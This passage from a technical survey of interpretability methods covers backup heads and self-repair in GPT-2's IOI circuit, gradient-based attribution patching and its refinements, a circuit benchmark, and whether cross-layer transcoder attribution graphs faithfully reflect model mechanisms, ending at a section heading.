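for some fixed vector $w$. While $q=1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $a_b$. Ablating $b$ therefore changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula, so any score based on a component's activation, derivative and single-ablation effect must rate the two equally. Once $q=0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, and ablating $b$ removes $w$ while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

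The proof doesn't cover scores that compare components with each other, or an inspection of the weights. It also describes a perfectly dormant backup, whereas the IOI backups already contribute 0.57 between them. They nevertheless behave much like the construction:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
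| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 in the intact model but by 1.02 once the name movers are gone. Even with all 11 heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remains, so the model has other ways of favouring the correct name.

To test the score, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight backups ranked. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup (chance is 0.5). Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best attribution method that used only the intact model, a gradient method called GradDrop, reached 0.665. When they instead removed three other heads, chosen to match the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them, the score's AUC fell to about 0.40. The result therefore depends on which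 heads they removed, not only on how much damage the removal caused.

Still, only four of the eight top-ranked heads are known backups. Even in the intact model, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, well above the 0.665. The difference between GradDrop scores before and after the removal gives 0.938, so the gain comes mainly from comparing the two states.

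Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups are responsible for the repair. With the name movers removed, they held the eight backups at their original outputs so that the backups couldn't respond, and the logit difference fell by another 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they held the score's top eight heads instead, and by 1.36 when they held GradDrop's top eight. None of GradDrop's eight is a known backup, so a large drop doesn't show that the heads being held are backups.

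Other models have no documented backups to check against. In eight of them, from Pythia 160M to Llama 3.1 8B, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the score. In every model, this did more damage than removing the induction heads with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7 across model families. However, choosing the ten heads with GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, gave an average of 6.9, and Qwen2.5 7B raises both averages considerably. The test also counts damage from heads that matter whether or not the induction heads are present, so it is weak evidence of dormant backups in these models. A more direct test compared the score with measured repair for four kinds of primary set, with three prompt templates for each. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

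### Overdetermination and broken chains

Philosophers of causation have long discussed similar cases. Ablation relies on the counterfactual theory, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two problems this theory creates for interpretability.

The first is overdetermination. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Removing one throw would not save the bottle, just as lowering one input to $\max(a,b)$ does not change the result when the two are equal. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise, philosophers call it preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a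 large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up in these models, so each has a measurable share.

Mueller expects single ablations to find the active component but miss its backup. If the backup is perfect, they would miss both, because removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. A pathway graph built from single ablations can therefore omit every route to the answer. A graph built from contributions includes the active route but doesn't show that another would replace it if it were removed.

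The other problem is non-transitivity: A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducks, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Write $A=1$ if the boulder falls, $B=1$ if he ducks and $C=1$ if he survives:

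$$B=A,\qquad C=1-A+AB.$$

When the boulder falls, forcing $B$ to 0 changes $C$ from 1 to 0. But without this intervention, $C$ is 1 whether $A$ is 0 or 1. If we freeze the factor $A$ in the product at its value when the boulder falls, the second equation becomes $C=1-A+B$. The graph then has a direct path of weight −1 from boulder to survival and a chain of weight +1 through ducking. Someone who looked only at the chain would conclude that the boulder saves the hiker.

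Even without a second path to cancel the effect, $A$ can also affect $B$ and $B$ affect $C$ without $A$ affecting $C$. Let $B=A$ and $C=\max(B-1,0)$, and suppose $A$ only takes the values 0 and 0.5. Changing $A$ changes $B$, and forcing $B$ from 0 to 2 changes $C$, but changing $A$ never changes $C$ because $B$ stays below 1. This can't happen in a linear system, where the effect along a chain is the product of its nonzero weights.

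Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee transitivity. Some value of A must produce each possible value of B, and every path from A to C must run through B. Neither is likely to hold for single neurons or heads, because many components influence B and many paths bypass it. The entire residual stream can meet the second condition, but it is hard to interpret as a unit. So Mueller advises reading each edge as a local relationship and drawing no conclusions about components that an edge doesn't connect directly.

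Removing every component without a measurable effect on the output can also discard components that influence the remaining ones. Mueller re-examined a published circuit that Pythia 70M uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature for predicting the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into this feature. When he searched for components that affect the feature itself, he found earlier ones that respond to particular numbers and to lists of numbers.

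### Does ablation understate importance, or does contribution overstate it?

Backup heads support the view that ablation understates importance. The name movers produced most of the result on the original run, and the loss is small because other heads began to compensate after the ablation. Erasure supports the view that ablation measures importance correctly. If a later component always subtracts $0.7x$ in response to $x$, the net gain was never more than $0.3x$, which is what ablation measures.

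A toy model by McGrath and colleagues distinguishes erasure from self-repair. A component writes a value $u$, and a later component adds its own response. Whether or not the first component is present, the output is 0 with complete erasure and $u$ with complete self-repair. Ablating the first component therefore has no effect in either case, but on the original run $u$ reaches the output only with self-repair. The IOI name movers show both effects, since the backups replace part of their contribution and the negative name movers cancel part of it.

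Contribution and ablation also measure different effects. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect of a component as the change in the output when one alters it and resets all other components to their original values. This is Pearl's natural direct effect applied to a component. If one also fixes the normalization scale, the logits depend linearly on the component's output, so setting that output to zero lowers each logit by exactly the component's contribution. Direct logit attribution therefore correctly measures a component's causal effect in an experiment where nothing downstream responds. The table compares this experiment with others on the IOI prompts.

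| Intervention | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Remove the name movers, hold everything downstream fixed | 2.52 |
| Remove the name movers, hold only the backups fixed | 0.85 |
| Remove the name movers, let everything respond | 0.28 |
| Remove the name movers and the backups | 1.30 |

The 0.28 indicates how the model would perform without the name movers, while the 2.52 measures what those heads wrote on the original run, including the part that the negative name movers cancelled.

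An S-inhibition head works mainly through the name movers, so its direct effect indicates little about its role. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the answer, because only attention can carry its output to the final position. To measure the effects of such components, one has to let some later components respond and hold the rest fixed, as path patching does. Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching, freezing normalization, and avoiding zero ablation as ways to limit the side effects of ablation.

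## How well do gradients predict the effects of interventions?

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, but it needs a separate run of the network for every component and every pair of prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. These estimates are linear, so their errors show how well a linear weight predicts an intervention's effect.

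### Attribution patching

Let $L(n)$ be the score of interest, such as a logit difference, as a function of one component's output $n$. If $n'$ is the component's output on the altered prompt, noising changes the score by $L(n')-L(n)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the original run gives

$$L(n')-L(n)\approx (n'-n)\cdot\nabla L(n).$$

Neel Nanda proposed this estimate, called attribution patching, in 2022. One forward pass on each prompt records $n$ and $n'$ for every component, and one backward pass computes every gradient, so three passes replace thousands or billions. A version called edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of a single connection from component $u$ to component $v$ by multiplying the change in the output of $u$ by the gradient with respect to the input of $v$.

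The formula has the same form as $w(x'-x)$, the effect of a change along a path in a linear system. By the chain rule, the gradient is found by multiplying the derivatives along each route from the component to the output, then adding up the products for all routes. Unlike a decomposition with frozen attention patterns, the gradient includes routes through queries and keys. The estimate is exact if the network is linear between $n$ and $n'$. Otherwise, its error comes from curvature, which also causes interactions.

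The error can be large when a softmax is saturated. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens with values 1 and 0. Its output is its attention weight on the first token, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between the two attention scores. If $s$ is 8 on the original prompt and −2 on the altered one, patching $s$ lowers the output from 0.9997 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at $s=8$ is 0.000335, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 10 × 0.000335 ≈ 0.003, about 260 times too small.

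The error depends on the starting point. From the altered prompt, the slope is 0.105 and the predicted rise is 1.05, fairly close to the true 0.88. From $s=0$, the slope is 0.25 and the predicted rise when $s$ increases to 8 is 2, but the output can't rise by more than 0.5.

With some scores, the gradient-based estimate is zero for every component. Researchers sometimes measure the effect of patching by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. Hanna and colleagues point out that this divergence is at its minimum on the original run, so its gradient there is zero regardless of how much patching would change the output.

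### Averaging over blended inputs

Hanna and colleagues address the problem of zero gradients with integrated gradients, an older technique for dividing a prediction among its input features. Their method, EAP-IG, keeps the change in the output of $u$ but averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the original token embeddings $x$ and the altered ones $x'$:

$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\right).$$

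Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the two outputs of $u$. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$. In the softmax example, if $s$ moves evenly between its two values, the predicted drop is 0.75 with five steps and gets closer to 0.88 with more.

However, blending the inputs changes the background along with the component, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate quite the same effect as noising. In the earlier product $y=M\cdot B$, $M$ falls from 2 to 1 and $B$ from 3 to 1. If both change linearly, the average gradient for $M$ is the average of $B$, so $M$ gets a credit of 2, halfway between its denoising effect of 1 and its noising effect of 3. $B$ gets 3, and the credits add up to the total effect of 5. Plain attribution patching gives $M$ the correct noising effect of 3, because the output is linear in $M$ while $B$ stays fixed.

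In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with exact patching on every task, always above 0.8. But its total error wasn't consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the connections agreed better with exact patching. EAP-IG was better at identifying the most important connections, roughly the top 50.

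That advantage can determine whether a circuit works. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they contained 1,000 connections. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for this task. On IOI, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80%.

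### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues fix attribution patching differently in their method AtP\*. When they estimate the effect of patching a query or key, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. In the softmax example, this gives the correct drop of 0.88 because the output is linear in the attention weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

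They found a second kind of error, which occurs when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total effect is only 0.001. Later components can cause this near-cancellation by erasing an earlier component's output.

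Their remedy, GradDrop, sets the gradient through one layer to zero, repeats this for each layer in turn, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect of −0.9, the direct effect of 1 remains, so the component gets a high score. This score no longer estimates the effect of patching, but it identifies components that an experimenter should check. (Gong and colleagues used GradDrop for comparison in their search for backup heads.)

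Kramár and colleagues intend the estimates for this kind of preselection. They then patch the highest-scoring components exactly, which reveals any that don't matter. Missing an important component is therefore the worse error, so they measured how many forward passes each method needs to find the components with the largest true effects. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of the methods that don't use gradients, such as patching random groups of components. AtP\* improved on attribution patching.

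Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement for attention components on a prompt that asks Pythia 12B which country Barcelona is in. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. These 2024 experiments covered single neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of single heads. Nanda suspected that the linear estimate would be worse for replacing a whole layer's output, which is a larger change.

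### Partly frozen gradients

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The method, relevance patching, still multiplies this coefficient by the change in activation, and it takes no more compute than attribution patching. Its rules treat normalization denominators, attention weights and the nonlinear factor in an activation function as constants. In a gated MLP, they also halve the gradient through each of the two branches. Golden's detached Jacobian holds the same quantities constant but omits the halving, so relevance patching also tests whether gradients computed with these quantities frozen predict the effects of interventions.

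Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran the test on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. They used eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, two Pythia models, two Qwen2 models and Gemma 2 2B. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching was also clearly better for the residual stream, but its gains for attention outputs were smaller.

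This may be because replacing a whole MLP output or residual stream is often a large change. A frozen weight can be badly wrong for small changes, but in the earlier example $y=x\cdot x$, the frozen form correctly predicts the effect of removing the whole input, and the gradient does not. Nanda had already found that attribution patching fails for the residual stream, mainly because its activations are large and layer normalization is nonlinear. Attribution patching also does poorly for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, which works like an extension of the embedding.

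One badly estimated layer with a large effect can ruin a correlation, so the correlation of 0.006 may understate how well attribution patching works for the other layers. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. It would still be 1 if every prediction were twice the true effect.

Freezing attention can also make predictions worse. In the softmax example, a frozen attention weight predicts no change, which is even less accurate than the gradient's prediction. On IOI prompts, the attention rule gives S-inhibition heads no credit for steering the name movers' attention. This may partly explain the smaller gains for attention outputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest choosing the rules for attention more carefully.

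They also searched Pythia 70M for circuits of learned features involved in subject-verb agreement. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and it required less computation.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by the circuits they produce. Its four tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A fifth model was trained to have a known IOI circuit.

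Each method scores the connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Everything outside a circuit takes its values from an altered prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of circuit $\mathcal C$ in the full network $\mathcal N$ is

$$f(\mathcal C)=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. One measure, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, so it rewards circuits that do the task well. The other, the circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1. It rewards circuits that match the full model, including the parts that harm its performance. The table gives some of the distances, where 0 is best.

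| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5, IOI | Qwen2.5, multiple choice | Llama 3.1, IOI | Llama 3.1, hard ARC questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
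| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The version of EAP-IG that blends inputs did best on average over both measures, though plain EAP often came close. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models. It did best on GPT-2 small but was much worse than its approximations on Qwen2.5. In the model with the known circuit, it usually ranked true connections below false ones, with an AUC of 0.28 compared with 0.73 for EAP.

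Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why EAP did better than exact patching. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, while a circuit test replaces many connections together. The second reason applies to EAP too, so it doesn't by itself explain why EAP did better. The benchmark doesn't measure how accurately gradients estimate single effects. On Qwen2.5, EAP scores closer to the exact ones would have produced worse circuits.

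Information flow routes score a connection by how similar the earlier component's output is to the later component's input on an ordinary run, without using gradients or an altered prompt. On IOI in Llama 3.1, the resulting circuits were worse than random ones.

Part of the gradient methods' advantage comes from using the same altered prompts as the test. When Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with average activations instead, its distance on GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.28, the same as for information flow routes. On Llama 3.1, however, it rose only from 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 0.84 for information flow routes, so using the same prompts can't explain the whole advantage.

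### How far does local linearity reach?

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) finds that a small linear model can predict where an intervention will have the most effect. The paper studies the residual stream at the last token in GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. For each of ten classification tasks, such as detecting toxicity or irony, it defines a "concept direction" at every layer by subtracting one class's average stream from the other's and scaling the result to length 1.

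They then compute the Jacobian $A_\ell$ of each transformer block $\ell$ and reduce it to 32 dimensions. The first dimension is the concept direction, and the other 31 are directions that a disturbance along it tends to excite in later layers. If $P_\ell$ is the matrix of these directions and $\delta x_\ell$ a small change in the stream, the reduced state $r_\ell=P_\ell^T\delta x_\ell$ evolves approximately as

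$$r_{\ell+1}\approx P_{\ell+1}^{T}A_\ell P_\ell\,r_\ell .$$

The product of these matrices over the remaining layers predicts how strongly a change at a given layer will affect the final concept score. Holding the earlier tokens fixed introduces no error, because a change at the last token can't affect them. The prediction also accounts for changes in attention patterns and normalization, because the Jacobian includes their derivatives.

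To test the predictions, Nettasinghe and Joseph added a vector of length 0.1 along the concept direction at each layer in turn, first with a positive and then with a negative sign. They calculated the measured sensitivity as half the difference between the two results, divided by 0.1. They then correlated the predicted and measured sensitivities across layers and averaged the correlations over the tasks.

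| Model | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The agreement improves with model size, though there are only three models, all from the same family, and the trend doesn't hold for every task. The test also provides little evidence about large interventions, because taking the difference between a positive and a negative step cancels quadratic curvature. For $y=x^2$ at $x=3$, equal steps in both directions give a sensitivity of exactly 6 whatever their size, even though raising $x$ from 3 to 4 raises $y$ by 7. So the high correlations mainly show that 32 dimensions are enough to reproduce the network's derivatives.

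Nettasinghe and Joseph also used their linear model to plan changes at several layers of GPT-2 Large at once. They divided the change among layers in proportion to each layer's predicted sensitivity, then searched for the smallest overall strength that shifted the concept score by a target amount of 0.05 to 0.2. Dividing the change equally among all layers typically took two to five times as much energy, measured as the sum of the squared strengths, to reach the same target. The linear model, which they describe as deliberately local, therefore gave a good way to divide the change, but they found the necessary strength by running the full network.

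Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, found that a single linear approximation is much less adequate for larger joint changes. To get Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B to perform tasks such as translating a word into French without examples, they added values to a small number of "neurons" (single coordinates of the attention heads' outputs at the last token). The starting value for each neuron was the average difference between its activation with ten worked examples in the prompt and with none.

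Their worked example shows why the approximation needs updating. Let $f(x)=a_2a_3$, where $a_2$ and $a_3$ are both copies of $a_1=x$. Adding $\delta_1$ to $a_1$ and $\delta_2$ to $a_2$ changes the output by

$$2x\delta_1+\delta_1^2+x\delta_2+\delta_1\delta_2 .$$

With $x=3$, $\delta_1=1$ and $\delta_2=2$, the output rises by 15, but gradients from the original run predict a rise of $6+6=12$. Adding $\delta_2$ first raises the gradient with respect to $a_1$ from 6 to 8, so recomputing that gradient before adding $\delta_1$ gives a total prediction of $6+8=14$. This recovers the interaction $\delta_1\delta_2=2$, and the remaining error of 1 comes from the curvature in $\delta_1$ alone.

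The same problems occur in Llama 3.2. Ernst and colleagues sampled neurons from the 16 with the largest predicted benefit for translation into French and found that some lowered the logit of the correct word. Pairs of neurons in different layers also interacted. For all 12 tasks, they compared two methods of choosing 64 neurons. The simple method used the gradient once, then found the best common strength for all the neurons. The iterative method recomputed the gradient after each step and adjusted both the choice of neurons and their individual strengths. Across the three models and two groups of tasks, average accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.74 with the simple method and from 0.86 to 0.98 with the iterative one, compared with 0.01 to 0.28 without any intervention.

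This gain can't all be due to interactions, because the iterative method also corrects for curvature in each neuron's own effect, gives every neuron its own strength, and uses up to 50 steps to minimize the prediction error on training prompts. With several thousand neurons instead of 64, the simple method's average rose to between 0.80 and 0.88, while the iterative method averaged 0.89 to 0.99.

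Ernst and colleagues also compared partly frozen gradients with ordinary ones. Their simple method chose 64 neurons using propagation rules similar to those in relevance patching. With ordinary gradients instead, average accuracy was lower in three of the six combinations of model and task group and higher in the other three. So the large advantage of relevance patching for MLP outputs doesn't carry over consistently to choosing single coordinates of attention heads.

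The results of the two 2026 studies don't conflict, because the interventions differ in several ways.

| | Nettasinghe and Joseph | Ernst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 8B |
| What changes | The stream at the last token, along one direction per layer | Chosen coordinates of attention heads at the last token, across layers |
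| Size of the change | Length 0.1 in the main test, 0.01 to 0.5 in further checks | The average difference made by ten worked examples, rescaled |
| Result measured | Sensitivity of a concept score | Whether the first token of the answer is correct |

In both studies, researchers found a useful direction from a single linear approximation, then ran the network to adjust how strongly to apply it. The greater linearity of GPT-2 Large might still matter for bigger interventions, but neither study tested this. One could test it by gradually enlarging the same intervention in models of different sizes and recording how large it gets before the linear prediction of its effect becomes inaccurate.

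## Do attribution graphs show pathways that the model itself uses?

Attribution patching estimates the effects of interventions on the network under study, so its errors come from treating that network as linear. Attribution graphs have a further source of error because their pathways run through a substitute network, which Ameisen and colleagues trained to imitate the original. A weight can be correct for the substitute but wrong for the original. They studied two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model called 18L and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

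### From transcoders to a local replacement model

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes pathways through neurons hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features that are easier to interpret, but they don't describe how the layer computed those activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) instead used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once.

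Ameisen and colleagues extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell}=\operatorname{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

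JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalized error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a normalized error of 21.7%.

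The replacement model uses these predictions in place of all the MLP outputs. For 18L, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts came from varied text, and Ameisen and colleagues excluded trivial cases by keeping only those that 18L completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model falls short partly because errors in early layers feed into later ones. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) reports a similar problem in the image model ViT-B/32, where replacing a few late MLPs hardly affected the results, but replacing the MLPs in all layers and at all positions had a larger effect.

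A substitute whose output differs from the model's on half of such prompts is unreliable for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It keeps the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed at their values from the original run. It also adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's prediction. All its activations and logits then match the original exactly.

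The error terms guarantee this match. Even if a transcoder predicted zero everywhere, the error terms would contain the entire MLP output and the match would still be exact.

### What is linear in an attribution graph?

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

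$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $h_t$ is the target's total input before its threshold. The coefficient $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route from the vectors that $s$ writes to the vector with which $t$ reads, through the residual stream and the OV matrices of the attention heads. Routes through other features don't count towards it, because they appear in the graph as chains of edges.

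Only the input $h_t$ is linear, and only on this prompt. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.8 from one source and 0.7 from another. Its input is 1.5, which is above the threshold, so its activity is also 1.5. Removing the first source lowers the input by 0.8, as the edge weight implies. The remaining 0.7 is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and its activity falls by 1.5.

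The attention patterns and the coefficients change from prompt to prompt. The part of $w_{s\to t}$ that runs through the residual stream alone stays the same, which suggests a way to find pathways that hold for all prompts. But a large coefficient between two features has no effect if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 features in 18L on about 150 million tokens. Many of even the very largest positive coefficients were between features that were never active on the same token.

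A complete graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale the weights so that every node's incoming edges sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of rescaled weights, the influence of one node on another along all paths is the corresponding entry of

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I ,$$

the same series as in linear path analysis. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

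Influence doesn't measure a net effect because it is calculated from absolute values. If a feature raises a logit by 3 directly and lowers it by 3 through another feature, its net contribution is zero, but both paths increase its influence score.

Influence also shows how much of a graph the transcoder explains. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through features rather than error terms. On one prompt, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, in which each feature writes only to its own layer.

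### How a substitute can give the right output in the wrong way

Transcoders learn to match each layer's output, so one might expect them to learn the same mechanism. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, uses the absolute value function to explain why they need not. A network can compute the absolute value of each coordinate of a vector with two neurons:

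$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

For the input $(1,-2,3)$, three neurons are active, and the output is $(1,2,3)$. Suppose this input is very common in the training data. A transcoder could then learn a single feature that detects the whole vector and writes $(1,2,3)$, so that one feature is active instead of three. Its output on this input would be exactly right. But changing the 3 to 0 would change only the third output of the network, whereas all three of the transcoder's outputs would shrink or vanish.

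Cross-layer features make another kind of divergence possible because they can write the result of a later step without waiting for the earlier one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The inputs are +1 or −1, and XOR is true when two inputs differ. As the project's blog post explains, the first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

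$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, then $e$ and $g$ are 1 and so is $i$. Forcing $e$ to 0 makes $i$ 0 as well.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The resulting graph has no path from $e$ to $i$, so it wrongly predicts that forcing $e$ to 0 leaves $i$ unchanged.

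The training objective rewards this shortcut. In the example, copying the network's neurons takes three active features, for $e$, $g$ and $i$, while the lookup table takes one. The penalty also depends on the length of a feature's output, but it joins the outputs to all layers into one vector before measuring that length. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of 2, while four separate features, each writing one of these vectors, would have a total length of 4.

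A commenter on the post objected that a circuit's unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the network on inputs other than +1 and −1. That test would be useful, but the disagreement about $e$ is already enough to make the unfaithfulness matter for causal claims.

It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models because their true mechanisms are unknown. In GPT-2 small, the project's cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, features in layers 0 and 1 made nearly all the contribution to the top answer with a cross-layer transcoder, whereas the contribution built up steadily over the layers with per-layer transcoders. These results would be expected if cross-layer features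 skip steps, but also if they correctly merge a signal that several layers merely repeat, as Ameisen and colleagues designed them to do.

Both may happen in one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, in which 18L completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if it also occurs in 18L, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here.

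### Constrained and iterative patching

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They can't simply add the feature's output vector at every layer it writes to, because that could count part of its effect twice. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the model's layer 3 may already respond to the change at layer 2, so adding the feature's layer 3 output could repeat part of that response.

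Their solution, constrained patching, fixes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. For a feature in layer 1 and a range ending at layer 5, they take the MLP outputs from the original run, change the feature's contribution to each, and hold the outputs at these values through layer 5. From layer 6 on, the original MLPs compute their outputs as usual. A feature in layer 3 may receive a different input, but it can't change the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, which are fixed.

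Iterative patching instead recomputes the features within the range, so they can pass the change on. However, it calculates these effects with the transcoder, whose errors accumulate from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing graphs.

Attention patterns keep their values from the original run in both the graph and the experiments, so direct edges are, in Ameisen and colleagues' words, "nearly forced to be confirmed". Changing a source's activation from $a_s$ to $a_s'$ changes the target's input by $w_{s\to t}(a_s'-a_s)$, where $w_{s\to t}$ comes from the same vectors and matrices as the edge. When the range ends at the layer where the target reads the stream, the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so agreement is guaranteed.

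Suppose a graph contains a chain from feature A through B and C to a token. Suppressing A will suppress B almost automatically, so the informative results are the effects on C and the token's logit. Those effects depend on how the original MLPs respond, and the graph can be wrong about that.

### How accurately do the graphs predict perturbations?

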